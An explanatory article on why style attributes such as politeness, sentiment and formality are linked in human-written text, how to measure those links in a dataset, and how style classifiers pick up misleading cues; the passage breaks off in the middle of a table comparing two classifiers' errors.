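# How Writing Styles Are Linked in Text Data, and Why Controlling One Changes Others

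## Why styles go together in human writing

A style attribute is a measurable property of how somebody writes, such as politeness, formality, sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) or length. People rarely vary one attribute alone. For example, an editor who wants to make "Thanks so much for your help last week. Could you please send me the data?" less polite might cut it to "Send me the data." This also removes "thanks" and "help", the only warm words in the request, so its sentiment drops to neutral. If the editor goes further and writes "You still haven't sent me the data", the sentiment becomes negative, even though the editor only wanted to make the request less polite.

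Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human text, and they pick up such combinations in the process. A coupling is a statistical link between two attributes, so knowing one helps to predict the other. The target attribute is the one someone sets out to change, and a side effect is an unrequested change in another attribute. Kang and Hovy (2021) call the side effect "style drift" in *Style is NOT a single variable*, a study of fifteen styles in English text. Other terms also vary between papers. In *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022) call formality a style and use "attribute" for its value, formal or informal.

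A confounder is a third factor that influences both an attribute and the rest of the text, and so links them. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) found that politeness differs a good deal between the programming-language communities on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. The community a person posts in affects both how polite the post is and which technical words it contains, so politeness and vocabulary go together in the data although neither influences the other.

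There are four usual ways to control a model's style. Training adjusts the model's weights on examples of the style. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and uses a style classifier, a second model that scores text for one attribute, to influence which words the first model chooses. Prompting asks for the style in the instructions. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. In all four cases the model learned its styles from people, so it helps to know why people's styles go together. They do so for different reasons, and some of the links are worth having.

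### Shared means

Sometimes a single phrase expresses two attributes. The best-studied case is politeness and positive sentiment. The theory behind it comes from *Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978), which compared Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. The theory starts from "face", the public image that every member of a society wants others to uphold. Chen's *Chinese Politeness* describes two sides of face: negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish that at least some other people approve of what one wants. Much of ordinary talk threatens one or the other. A request, for example, threatens the hearer's negative face, since the hearer was presumably doing something else.

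Speakers soften the threat in two ways. With positive politeness they give the hearer some of the approval that people want: they thank, they praise, they joke, they talk as members of the same group. With negative politeness they make the imposition look smaller, and so they apologise, hedge, and ask indirectly. (The name is unlucky. Negative politeness has nothing to do with negative sentiment.)

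A Wikipedia editor's comment, "Nice work so far on your rewrite," is an example of the first kind. It is polite because it praises, and praise is inherently positive, so removing the positive wording would also remove the politeness.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how much of politeness works like this. They collected requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and paid annotators to rate more than 10,000 of them on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". Five annotators rated each request, and they had to imagine that a co-worker had emailed it. After rescaling, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. For each politeness strategy, the researchers then computed the average score of the Wikipedia requests that contained it. The table gives some of their results; its last column is a plain reading of the words, not a measurement.

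| Strategy | Example | Average politeness | Sentiment of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | positive |
| Praise | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | positive |
| Indirect opening | "By the way, where did you find" | 0.63 | neutral |
| "Could you" or "Would you" | | 0.47 | neutral |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | negative, if anything |
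| Any word from a list of positive words | "This is a great way to deal" | 0.12 | positive |
| "Can you" or "Will you" | | 0.09 | neutral |
| Insisting on facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | neutral |

Thanks and praise score highest for politeness, as the theory would predict. Requests that contain a positive word score only 0.12, barely above average, so the link between politeness and positive sentiment comes from thanks and praise rather than from positive words in general. "Could you" and "can you" differ in politeness by more than 0.12, though neither expresses any sentiment. Apologies are also more polite than average, even though a crude sentiment score would count words like "sorry" and "bother" as negative.

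These averages don't isolate the effect of each phrase. As the researchers point out, polite people combine strategies, so some of the politeness credited to "could you" must come from the "please" and thanks near it. Still, a writer who wants to be polite without being warm can use any of the negative politeness strategies. The phrases that politeness and warmth share link the two styles strongly only when a writer turns to thanks and praise first.

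The mix of strategies also varies by culture. Chen describes two decades of heavy criticism of the theory on this point, and a series of rival theories. Chen's own early work found that Brown and Levinson's account fits how speakers of American English respond to compliments, but that a rule of modesty fits Chinese speakers better. A modest response plays down the praise, so the more polite reply among Chinese speakers may well be the less positive one. In *Politeness and impoliteness*, Brown (2017) reviews forty years of the research she helped to start and describes a move towards treating politeness as something people negotiate within a conversation and a culture. The scores in the table are best read as American annotators' judgments of requests between Wikipedia editors.

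### Shared situation

Brown and Levinson defined politeness to include "both polite friendliness and polite formality". Friendliness explains why politeness is linked with positive words, but formality needs a different explanation, because a text can be formal without any single phrase making it so.

*A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) illustrates formality with the pair "Gotta see both sides of the story" and "You have to consider both sides of the story". The formal sentence has a subject, a longer verb and no slang. A lawyer writing to a judge would make all these choices, and would probably also write longer sentences and leave out jokes. The situation determines these choices together, so the lawyer doesn't decide each one separately.

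Gracheva (2023), following the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, describes registers as varieties of language that a culture recognises and associates with a "situation of use". Biber studied registers by counting grammatical features in a large collection of texts and then running a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together. The most important group, or dimension, has at one end private verbs (verbs such as "think" and "feel"), the present tense, contractions, questions, pronouns, and clauses that drop the word "that". At the other end, these features are scarce, and texts contain dense, exact information instead. The University of Bamberg text *Dimensions of English* describes the first end as interactional, affective and generalised.

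This one dimension combines contractions, which affect formality; private verbs, which relate to feeling; and density of information, which affects how hard a text is to read. A model that has learned the dimension from data will therefore change all three when someone asks for "more formal" text. The writing situation is a confounder because it influences each attribute, and the attributes need not influence each other.

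The link between formality and reading difficulty doesn't seem to arise only because people write formally about hard subjects. In *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, Schoch, Du and Ji (2021) studied a well-known collection in which paid workers had rewritten informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, in a formal style, so both versions in each pair have the same subject. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart using one kind of feature at a time. Measures of reading difficulty alone gave 62 to 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing and about 81 for all the features together. Pronouns, subjectivity and sentiment gave only 52 to 53. In this collection, then, making sentences more formal also made them somewhat harder to read, but changed their sentiment very little.

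Power is also part of a writer's situation, and the same person writes differently when their standing changes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that more polite Wikipedia editors are more likely to be elected to high-status positions, and that they become less polite once elected.

If these attributes go together because of the situation people write in, the links between them should weaken when everyone writes in much the same situation. *Frustrated, Polite or Formal* (Chhaya, Chawla and colleagues, 2018) comes close to testing this. It averages ten annotators' ratings of the frustration, formality and politeness of 960 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose staff email became public during a government investigation. Formality and politeness, which one might expect to rise together, had a correlation of −0.129, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1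 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation between formality and frustration was −0.183. For politeness and frustration, the paper's table gives −0.252 in one cell and −0.129 in the mirror-image cell, which should be identical, so one is presumably a mistake, but both values indicate a weak link.

Chhaya and colleagues interpret the negative signs as showing that frustrated emails are less polite and less formal. That is plausible, but the annotators marked frustration with negative numbers (−2 for "very frustrated"), so unless the researchers reversed this scale first, the signs would mean the opposite. The figure for formality and politeness doesn't depend on that scale, and it is more surprising. Emails of one or two sentences averaged 0.11 for formality and 0.35 for politeness, while those of six or more sentences averaged 0.65 and 0.64. Length alone should therefore have made the two attributes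 rise together, but overall they didn't.

The most likely explanation for the weak link between formality and politeness is that work email at a single firm is roughly one register, though Gracheva notes that registers vary a lot internally. Register can't make the two styles vary together if it hardly varies itself. A sample ranging from court filings to text messages would probably show a much closer link, but 960 emails from one company can't confirm this.

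### Social meaning

Readers can also learn something about a writer from their choice of words. Kang and Hovy summarise the theory behind this. The anthropologist Michael Silverstein used the term indexicality for the way a sign points to something in its context, including the speaker's gender, class, power or mood. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert built on Silverstein's idea, arguing that a feature of language first points to a social group, and then comes to point to the traits that people stereotypically attach to the group.

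Toshevska and Gievska quote "Many cause dyspnea, pleuritic chest pain, or both" as an example of expert medical writing. Replacing "dyspnea" with "shortness of breath" leaves the facts unchanged, but the reader pictures a different writer. People associate "dyspnea" with doctors, who are popularly seen as precise, detached and sure of themselves. So a writer who wants to sound like a doctor also writes precisely and with detachment, and a reader who sees the word expects this. These habits and expectations keep technical vocabulary linked to emotional distance, whatever doctors are really like.

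The strength of such links is hard to judge because the available measurements mix real behaviour with stereotype. Kang and Hovy ran their own classifier on a million tweets and found that its scores for formality correlated with its scores for having a master's degree, and its scores for informality with those for having stopped at high school. Two annotators rated the plausibility of each pairing 4.0 on a scale that went up to at least 5. But nobody knew how educated the people tweeting were, so the correlations are between the classifier's own guesses, and its guesses about education were poor. The annotators' ratings add little support, because people also find stereotypes plausible. Kang and Hovy knew this, and under their chart they warned readers not to draw unethical or misleading conclusions from it. Readers also rely on stereotypes when they mistake a dialect for rudeness.

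### Collection and labelling

Some couplings don't come from writers at all. Researchers create them when they gather texts and label them.

Datasets for different styles tend to come from different sources. The standard politeness data come from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, the standard formality data from Yahoo Answers, and much of the sentiment data from reviews of films, products and restaurants. A typical polite sentence on Stack Exchange might be "Could you post the full OpenCV error?" (OpenCV is a software library for processing images.) Nothing in such sentences separates the courteous wording from the software topic, so a model trained on them can associate both with politeness. When Kang and Hovy used a politeness classifier to guide a text generator, the output contained many technical terms, including "OpenCV", "3D" and "bugs".

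Schoch and colleagues propose keeping two lists for every collection of styled text, one of the properties of the style itself and one of the properties that come from the collection's source, how it was made, and the annotators' background and perceptions. They argue that even two sets of restaurant reviews may not be equivalent if only one set is anonymous, because the named reviewers wrote under social pressure. For example, a named diner might write "The service could have been a little quicker", while an anonymous one might write "Useless waiters". If the two sets were pooled, whether a reviewer was named would predict both politeness and sentiment.

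Labels also link styles when the definitions of those styles overlap. Chhaya and colleagues deliberately let each annotator decide what counted as formal or polite. All ten annotators rated an email ending "Kind regards, Dan" as polite, but someone asked about its formality could reasonably point to "Kind regards" too. Specialists are no more consistent. Troiano and colleagues list "could you please" as typical of formal text, while Toshevska and Gievska's stock example of a change in *politeness* is turning "Send me the data" into "Could you please send me the data?" To show a formal sentence becoming informal, Troiano and colleagues turn "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?", which most people would call rude.

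If researchers surveying the field can't separate formality from politeness, annotators paid by the item won't either. Kang and Hovy had five people label the same texts for fifteen styles. Agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, reached 0.81 for sentiment and 0.75 for politeness, but only 0.48 for formality. These figures suggest the problem is worse for formality, since a vague label leaves room for an annotator's opinion of something else to affect the rating.

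### Which couplings are worth keeping

When changing one style also changes another, a rough test of whether the second change is a defect is whether the person who asked for the first would, on seeing the second, have asked for it too. A hospital that makes its letters to patients more formal may also make them harder to read, which it almost certainly doesn't want. But if a company's replies to customers score higher on sentiment because more polite replies thank people more, few managers would complain.

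Kang and Hovy compare style to an orchestra in which a conductor controls how the instruments combine, and argue that a consistent combination of styles makes a text appropriate. If they are right, linking styles is part of writing well, and the problem with a request for positive but impolite text lies in the request itself. A model that could set each attribute to any value would then often write badly. Their evidence comes from guiding GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, towards two attributes at once. People rated how well the output showed the style on a scale from 1 to 5. Positive and polite text scored 3.11 and negative and impolite text 2.89, while negative and polite text scored 2.52 and positive and impolite text 2.45. The two lower-scoring pairs also seldom occur together in tweets, and the researchers conclude that some combinations are natural and others contradictory.

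The evidence for the conclusion is weak. When the same researchers asked for negative sentiment alone, the score was 2.4, so making negative text polite as well does not seem to have lowered the score. The evidence is stronger for positive and impolite text, which scored lower than either attribute alone (3.4 for positive and 2.8 for impolite). But even that low score may only mean that a weak generator had few examples to learn from, and a combination can be rare in the data without being unnatural.

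People can be negative and polite at once, or positive and impolite. Chen quotes a recorded reply to an invitation to drop in for coffee: "Well that's awfully sweet of you. I don't think I can make it". The speaker expresses appreciation, refuses, and then gives a reason. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, have found that speakers usually turn things down this way. Rejection letters, bad news from a doctor and most academic referee reports also have to be negative and polite, so a competent writer must be able to do both at once. Positive and impolite text is less common, but friends use it with each other ("You lucky so-and-so, you actually won it!").

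Where people can vary two attributes separately, however, there is a good case for letting users control them separately. Troiano and colleagues reason similarly about style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. If style and content are separate, it should be possible to change one and leave the other alone. The same should hold for two styles. Schoch and colleagues note that politeness can shift with social distance and power independently of how formal an email is. But Troiano and colleagues also ask whether all styles can be transferred, and they treat the answer as something to work out style by style.

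Neither view is right about every coupling, but the cause of a coupling is a fair guide to which one applies. The orchestra view is strongest when the same wording expresses both styles. If someone asks for thanks and praise, positive sentiment is part of the request, and a system that suppressed it would produce something odd. The view doesn't hold when someone asks only for politeness, because "could you" and an apology are polite without being positive. A model shouldn't always answer such a request with compliments, which are only one way of being polite.

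When styles go together because they share a situation, whether to keep them linked depends on what the user wants. A person who says "write this as a legal notice" wants the whole register, and would be annoyed to find contractions and exclamation marks in an otherwise formal text. The hospital wants only one or two features of the register. Keeping the styles linked is a sensible default in such cases, as long as the user can turn it off.

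Links between styles that come from social meaning deserve more suspicion. Nearly everyone who asks for technical vocabulary wants only the vocabulary, though a novelist who wants a pompous surgeon is asking for the stereotype and should get it. Even a system with perfect control over its text can't control readers' associations, so patients may find a text full of "dyspnea" cold however kind the rest of it is.

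There is no reason to preserve links between styles that are only accidents of how the data was collected. A user who asks for polite text does not want it to mention OpenCV. When style labels overlap, an apparent side effect may only reflect a disagreement about definitions. If a company's definition of "formal" includes saying please, then an increase in politeness is part of making its letters formal, not a side effect. The definition should therefore be settled before anyone measures anything.

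We usually don't know where a given coupling came from, although the discussion above assumes that we do. Kang and Hovy say that the correlations in their own results don't establish causation, which would require methods that control for confounders. A correlation between politeness and positive sentiment looks the same whether it comes from people thanking each other or from the choice of website where the text was collected.

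## Measuring how styles are linked in a dataset

Careful counting can rule out some explanations for a coupling and show which combinations of styles are rare in a model's training data. The procedure is to choose the attributes, label every text for all of them, count the combinations, compute a measure of association, check whether chance could explain it, look for rare combinations, and then repeat the count within each source or topic. This section uses an invented example of 1,000 online forum messages to measure how closely politeness and positive sentiment go together.

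### Choosing and labelling the attributes

The list of attributes should include the target attribute, any attributes that changing it might affect, and length, because many other measurements depend on it. *Meta-rater* (2025) compared 25 quality scores on 200,000 texts of the kind used to train language models, and found correlations above 0.85 among features such as word count, sentence count and entropy (roughly, how varied the words are). Two styles whose scores both rise with length will look linked even if they have nothing else in common.

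To measure how styles are linked, every text needs a label for each style. A thousand messages labelled for politeness and another thousand labelled for sentiment would show how common each style is, but not how often they occur together. When no dataset has both labels, a classifier can supply the missing one. *TyDiP* (2022), a study of politeness in nine languages, tested the link between politeness and formality by applying a classifier for one to texts labelled for the other. The result then depends on how people made the labelled texts. In the standard formality data, as *TyDiP* points out, writers often made a sentence formal by changing its punctuation, capitals or contractions, and these changes don't necessarily make it more polite.

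The measured links between attributes depend partly on whether the same rater labels them all. A rater who likes a text tends to score it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), on grading the writing of language learners, notes that high correlations between scores for different aspects of writing may be real or may come from halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect in language models that graded Brazilian school essays on five criteria. After allowing for essay quality and grader severity, the median correlation between six cheaper models' scores for different criteria was 0.31 when the model gave all five scores in one answer, and 0.16 when each criterion had a separate request. On two sets of English essays, the more halo-prone of two trained human raters showed at least as much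 halo as any model. It is therefore worth paying for a separate pass through the texts for each attribute, ideally with different people or separate requests each time.

### From counts to a measure

Suppose the labels for the 1,000 messages come out like this.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Impolite | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

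The four inner cells show the joint distribution, or how often each combination of attribute values occurs. Eighty per cent of the polite messages are positive, compared with 30 per cent of the impolite ones and 55 per cent of all messages. If the two attributes were unrelated, 55 per cent of the 500 polite messages, or 275, would be positive, but 400 are.

The phi coefficient turns the table into one number. Multiply the two cells where the styles agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

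φ = (400 × 350 − 100 × 150) / √(500 × 500 × 550 × 450) ≈ 0.50

Phi is 0 when the attributes are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. It equals the ordinary (Pearson) correlation when polite and positive are coded as 1 and their opposites as 0, so it can be compared with correlations between scores on a scale. But phi can be low for a rare style even when that style always occurs with another. If only 100 of the messages were polite, all 100 were positive, and half of all messages were positive, phi would be just 0.33.

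For labels with more than two values, such as topic, researchers often use mutual information, which is how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the average uncertainty (entropy) of the two labels puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

NMI = 2I(X;Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

For the forum messages, this comes to 0.19. The same table gave a phi of 0.50, so equal values on the two scales don't indicate equally strong links. *Organize the Web* (2025) found a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 between the topic and the format of web pages, and concluded that treating them as independent is a good approximation. In a two-by-two table with even totals, 0.10 would correspond to a phi of about 0.37, which few people would call independence. The comparison is loose because the paper's table has 24 topics and 24 formats, but it is a reason to check small values on this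 scale more closely.

A related measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, scores a single combination of values instead of the whole table. It compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It is 0.41 for polite and positive messages, and −0.35 for polite and negative ones.

### Chance and rare combinations

The usual test for a table of counts is the chi-squared test. In a two-by-two table, the statistic equals the number of texts times phi squared, here about 253, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. A range is more informative. With 1,000 messages, a phi of 0.50 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.45 and 0.55. This assumes that the messages are independent. If fifty people wrote all of them, the uncertainty is larger, because one effusive person can account for much of the count in a cell.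 Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* by averaging the passages from each document before computing correlations.

In a large dataset, even very weak links can be statistically significant. With 100,000 texts, a phi of 0.007 is significant at the 5 per cent level, but a link that small is too weak to matter. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Fifteen attributes make 105 pairs, and about five of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if no styles were linked.

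For training a model, the counts matter more than the coefficient. The rarest combination here is polite and negative, with 100 messages, compared with the 225 expected if the attributes were unrelated. If the researcher sets aside a tenth of the data for testing, the test set will contain about ten of these messages, too few to tell whether a model handles them well. Each added attribute also leaves fewer messages per combination. Five attributes with two values each make 32 combinations, so 1,000 messages would average 31 per combination, with far fewer in the rare ones.

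### Repeating the count within each topic

Now suppose that half the messages come from the forum's gardening board and half from its politics board.

| Board | Polite, positive | Polite, negative | Impolite, positive | Impolite, negative | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 360 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 40 | 60 | 70 | 330 | 0.22 |
| Both | 400 | 100 | 150 | 350 | 0.50 |

Within each board, the link between politeness and cheerfulness is much weaker. Board is a confounder because gardeners are mostly polite and cheerful, while people arguing about politics are mostly neither, so pooling them makes politeness look like a strong predictor of cheerfulness. The weaker link is still statistically significant on both boards, and it might come from thanks and praise, or from finer differences in topic within each board.

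Splitting the messages by topic also shows which combinations are rare. Of the 350 impolite and negative messages, 330 are about politics and only 20 are about gardening. A model trained on the pooled messages could easily learn to associate impoliteness with politics.

The same check applies to sources, such as the programming communities that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared. *Style or Content?* (2026) measures how closely a style label is tied to content. If a dataset has several equally common styles, and a share α of its content appears in all of them, knowing the content removes a share 1 − α of the uncertainty about the style. When every sentence has both a formal and an informal version, α is 1 and knowing the content does not help predict the style.

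But splitting the data by something that depends on the styles themselves can create a link between them. Suppose moderators delete every message that is both impolite and negative, leaving 650 messages. All the remaining impolite messages are positive, compared with 80 per cent of the polite ones, so politeness now seems to go with negative sentiment. Topic and source are usually safe to split by because they are settled before anyone writes the message.

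### Kang and Hovy's million tweets

The founding study of this kind is *xSLUE* (Kang and Hovy, 2019; revised 2021). Kang and Hovy used style classifiers to score each sentence in 1,000,000 tweets for 53 labels from fifteen styles ("formal" and "informal" are two labels of one style), then averaged the scores over each tweet. They correlated every label with every other and grouped the labels by Ward clustering, which starts with each label in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that can join with the least increase in spread. Politeness was grouped with positive sentiment, happiness and dominance (a feeling of being in control), while anger, disgust, sadness and fear formed another group. Two people rated the plausibility of some of the most strongly correlated pairs, and the average rating was 4.18, apparently out of 5.

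For politeness and sentiment, the study gives these four scores:

| | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Negative | 0.17 | 0.63 |

These can't be ordinary correlations between complementary labels. If a text's "impolite" score is one minus its "polite" score, any other label's correlations with the two must be equal and opposite. A correlation of 0.58 between positive and polite would force one of −0.58 between positive and impolite, but the study reports 0.21. Rescaling the usual range of −1 to 1 to run from 0 to 1 doesn't explain this either, since each row would then have to add up to 1. Kang and Hovy describe their measure as Pearson correlation "with Euclidean distance", but Pearson's formula doesn't use distance, so they may have converted the correlations into some kind of similarity score. It is believable that polite with positive and impolite with negative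 score well above the two mixed pairs, as they also do in the ratings of generated text that the study compares them with. But the sizes of the four numbers shouldn't be compared with any other figures, including the phi of 0.50 above.

The other checks in the study are weaker than they look. Kang and Hovy excluded correlations that weren't significant at the 5 per cent level, but with a million tweets even a correlation of 0.002 is significant. The average rating of 4.18 comes from pairs chosen for their high correlation, and without weakly correlated pairs for comparison it is hard to know what a low rating would have looked like. Many of the pairs were close to synonyms, such as happy emotion and positive sentiment, and one, Caucasian and not Hispanic, combined alternative labels from a single classifier. Less obvious pairs got lower ratings, such as 2.7 for high-school education with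 excitement and 3.0 for high-school education with offensive language.

### When the labels are predictions

The most serious weakness is that the classifiers' mistakes alone can create links. In another invented set of 1,000 messages, each of the four cells holds 250, so politeness and sentiment are unrelated. A politeness classifier that relies on warm words marks a fifth of the impolite, positive messages as polite, and a fifth of the polite, negative ones as impolite. It is still right 90 per cent of the time, but the counts become 300, 200, 200 and 300, and phi is 0.20.

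Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken the measured link. If the classifier mislabelled 10 per cent of the original forum messages at random, phi would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also distinguishes random from systematic error, and warns that either can distort results even when accuracy is high.

If the error is random, dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two labels' reliabilities corrects for it. Chhaya and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.73 for formality and 0.64 for politeness in their Enron emails, so their surprising correlation of −0.129 becomes about −0.19. Unreliable ratings therefore don't explain why the correlation is weak, unless the raters' errors in the two attributes were related.

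No such formula corrects systematic error, because the direction of the error depends on the labeller. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that different language models make different errors, which can bias the same estimate by different amounts. An easy way to check for this is to label the data twice with unrelated models. If the measured link changes a lot, errors by at least one model are creating or hiding part of it. Similar results don't rule out bias, because the models may share it.

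In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses whose answers they knew from human labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, most often by missing a real effect. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, so current ones would presumably do better. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of significance, so a finding based on a phi of 0.05 is generally less safe than one based on a phi of 0.50. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

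Kang and Hovy did collect human labels, for 500 texts in the published version (the 2019 version mentions 600). Half the texts come from the test portions of the existing style datasets and half are tweets, and five paid annotators labelled each text for all fifteen styles. The researchers started with batches of ten, checked the work by hand and blocked people who answered carelessly. They say that the human labels showed similar tendencies to the predictions, but that the set was too small for significance, so they reported the predictions instead. That is a fair reason for rare labels but not for politeness and sentiment, because with 500 texts any correlation above about 0.09 would be statistically significant. A table of the human labels for those two styles would have been better evidence than the predictions for the million tweets. However, asking the same people about all fifteen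 styles invites a halo effect, where their judgement of one style influences their judgement of the others, and texts drawn half from specialised datasets don't show how often combinations occur elsewhere.

### Newer measurements

The newer collections are much larger, but they mostly measure things other than style. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) correlated eleven quality ratings on 460,000 educational web texts. Most correlations were below 0.5, but nearly all the ratings were related to some degree. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) measured normalised mutual information between labels for web documents. The highest value, 0.41, was between two labels from the same theory of learning, and it reflects their overlapping definitions.

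Johnson and colleagues built the closest successor to the tweet study, a corpus of about 13 million passages from the training data of language models, scored for twelve narrative features such as emotion, conflict and sensory detail. They labelled about 400 passages by hand, had a language model label 25,000 more, and trained small classifiers on those labels to score the rest. The strongest correlation, 0.82, was between telling events from a character's viewpoint and describing that character's thoughts.

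Sources differ a lot in these features, with Reddit and old books scoring high on viewpoint, for example, and Wikipedia low. But the features vary almost as much within a source as in the whole corpus. The average standard deviation is 0.96 of the overall one within a source, and 0.89 within a format (blog, review, tutorial and so on). Squaring these figures suggests that sources account for about 8 per cent of the variance and formats for about 21 per cent. If those averages hold for viewpoint and thought, differences between formats could account for at most about 0.2 of the 0.82. Halo is harder to rule out, because the language model rated both features in a single answer.

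All these studies find links only among attributes that someone had labelled. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for such labels in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They recorded which of some 61,000 features each document activated, then looked for pairs of features with high pointwise mutual information but unrelated descriptions. To test the method, they hid ten unusual texts, including Croatian messages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method found the planted links, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

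In real internet comments, the method linked offensive language with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, a large training corpus, it linked question-and-answer text with software, which Jiang and colleagues traced to Stack Exchange. The same link explains the "OpenCV" in Kang and Hovy's polite output, and the method found it without anyone looking for it. Because the number of possible pairs is enormous, a person still has to read the top of the list and decide which ones matter.

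None of these newer studies measures politeness, formality and sentiment together, so anyone who needs those links will have to measure them in their own texts. A first estimate needs only a small sample. If the true phi is about 0.50, a random sample of 100 hand-labelled messages will usually give an estimate between 0.3 and 0.65, which is enough to know that asking for one style will probably change the other.

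## Checking whether a style classifier measures only its own style

Testing whether changing one style affects others requires a separate score for each style. These scores often come from classifiers, and a classifier trained on text where styles are linked tends to confuse them. For example, it may give a high politeness score to a message that is cheerful but not polite.

### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

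Of the invented forum messages, 400 are polite and positive, 100 are polite and negative, 150 are impolite and positive, and 350 are impolite and negative. Suppose an untrained politeness classifier gives every message a 50 per cent chance of being polite. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so at 50 per cent the loss is 0.69 per message.

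In this data, 73 per cent of the positive messages are polite, against 22 per cent of the negative ones. A classifier that detected only sentiment, and output those two rates as its probabilities of politeness, would cut its average loss to 0.56. Training therefore puts weight on positive words such as "great" and "lovely". The loss is the same whether a word makes a message polite or just tends to appear in polite messages.

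A politeness classifier learns to use phrases such as "please" and "could you", but it also gives weight to positive words such as "great", because many polite messages contain no stock phrase and sentiment is a useful clue in those. Topic words can become shortcuts in the same way, and so can dialect features in a toxicity classifier.

The shortcut is worth using when the goal is only to sort this forum's messages with few errors, because cheerful messages there are more likely to be polite. It becomes a problem when the score has to measure politeness alone, especially in text whose sentiment somebody has deliberately changed.

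An ordinary test set hides a classifier's reliance on another style. Researchers usually pick the test set at random from the data, so it has the same links between styles as the rest. On 100 random forum messages, a "politeness classifier" that calls every positive message polite and every negative one impolite would get about 75 right. On a set with 25 messages of each combination (polite and positive, polite and negative, impolite and positive, impolite and negative), it would get 50 right, no better than guessing.

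### Kang and Hovy's classifier experiment

Kang and Hovy trained one model on their datasets for all fifteen styles. The model receives a text and the name of a style, and writes the label. They tested it on each dataset's test set, then on the 500 texts that five people had labelled for every style. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

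| Style | Own test set | Texts labelled for all styles | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.6 | 84.6 | 0.81 |
| Politeness | 71.2 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| Formality | 89.9 | 35.0 | 0.48 |
| Offensiveness | 93.4 | 45.9 | 0.41 |
| Average | 65.9 | 40.7 | |

The fall from 65.9 to 40.7 does not isolate the effect of coupling, because too much else changed. Half of the 500 texts were tweets, whereas the formality data came from Yahoo Answers. The tweets were also unusual, chosen because the classifiers' scores varied a lot across styles. New annotators supplied the labels and could answer "neutral" for formality, which a classifier trained on "formal" and "informal" can't predict. Where annotators barely agree with each other, no classifier can agree well with all of them. In the table, the two styles with high annotator agreement lost 12 points or fewer, and the two with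 low agreement lost around 50.

*StyLEx* (Hayati, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers for eight styles on data from other sources, which gives some idea of how much scores drop on new texts. Seven of the classifiers lost between 9 and 17 points. The sentiment classifier lost about 10, so a change of source could explain most of the 12 points that sentiment lost in Kang and Hovy's experiment. It probably can't explain the 55 points that formality lost. Vague labels could account for much of the rest, though, and only error rates for each combination of styles would show how much is due to coupling.

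The eighth classifier in *StyLEx*, for politeness, gives more direct evidence of a wrong cue. Three people had marked which words in 500 sentences carried the style, and Hayati and colleagues trained a new version to predict those words as well as the label. The new version scored 74.2 on Enron emails, up from 71.5 for the ordinary classifier, but 65.8 on the original Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests, down from 68.0. This pattern would be expected if the ordinary classifier had relied on words that go with politeness only on those two sites, and the researchers did notice "many spurious content words" in that data. But the differences are small, and the new version made mistakes of its own. It labelled "please put them all back are you on dsl" as polite, apparently because of "please", although people had rated the request slightly impolite.

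Kang and Hovy's politeness score fell by only 7 points, but a politeness classifier trained partly on Stack Exchange still led their text generator to write about "OpenCV". A guided generator favours words that raise the classifier's score, so reading its output is an easy way to find out what those words are.

### Tests that expose the wrong cue

If the test set has labels for both styles, the first test is to count errors separately for each combination of the two labels. Suppose two politeness classifiers, A and B, each label another 1,000 forum messages.

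| Combination | Messages | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
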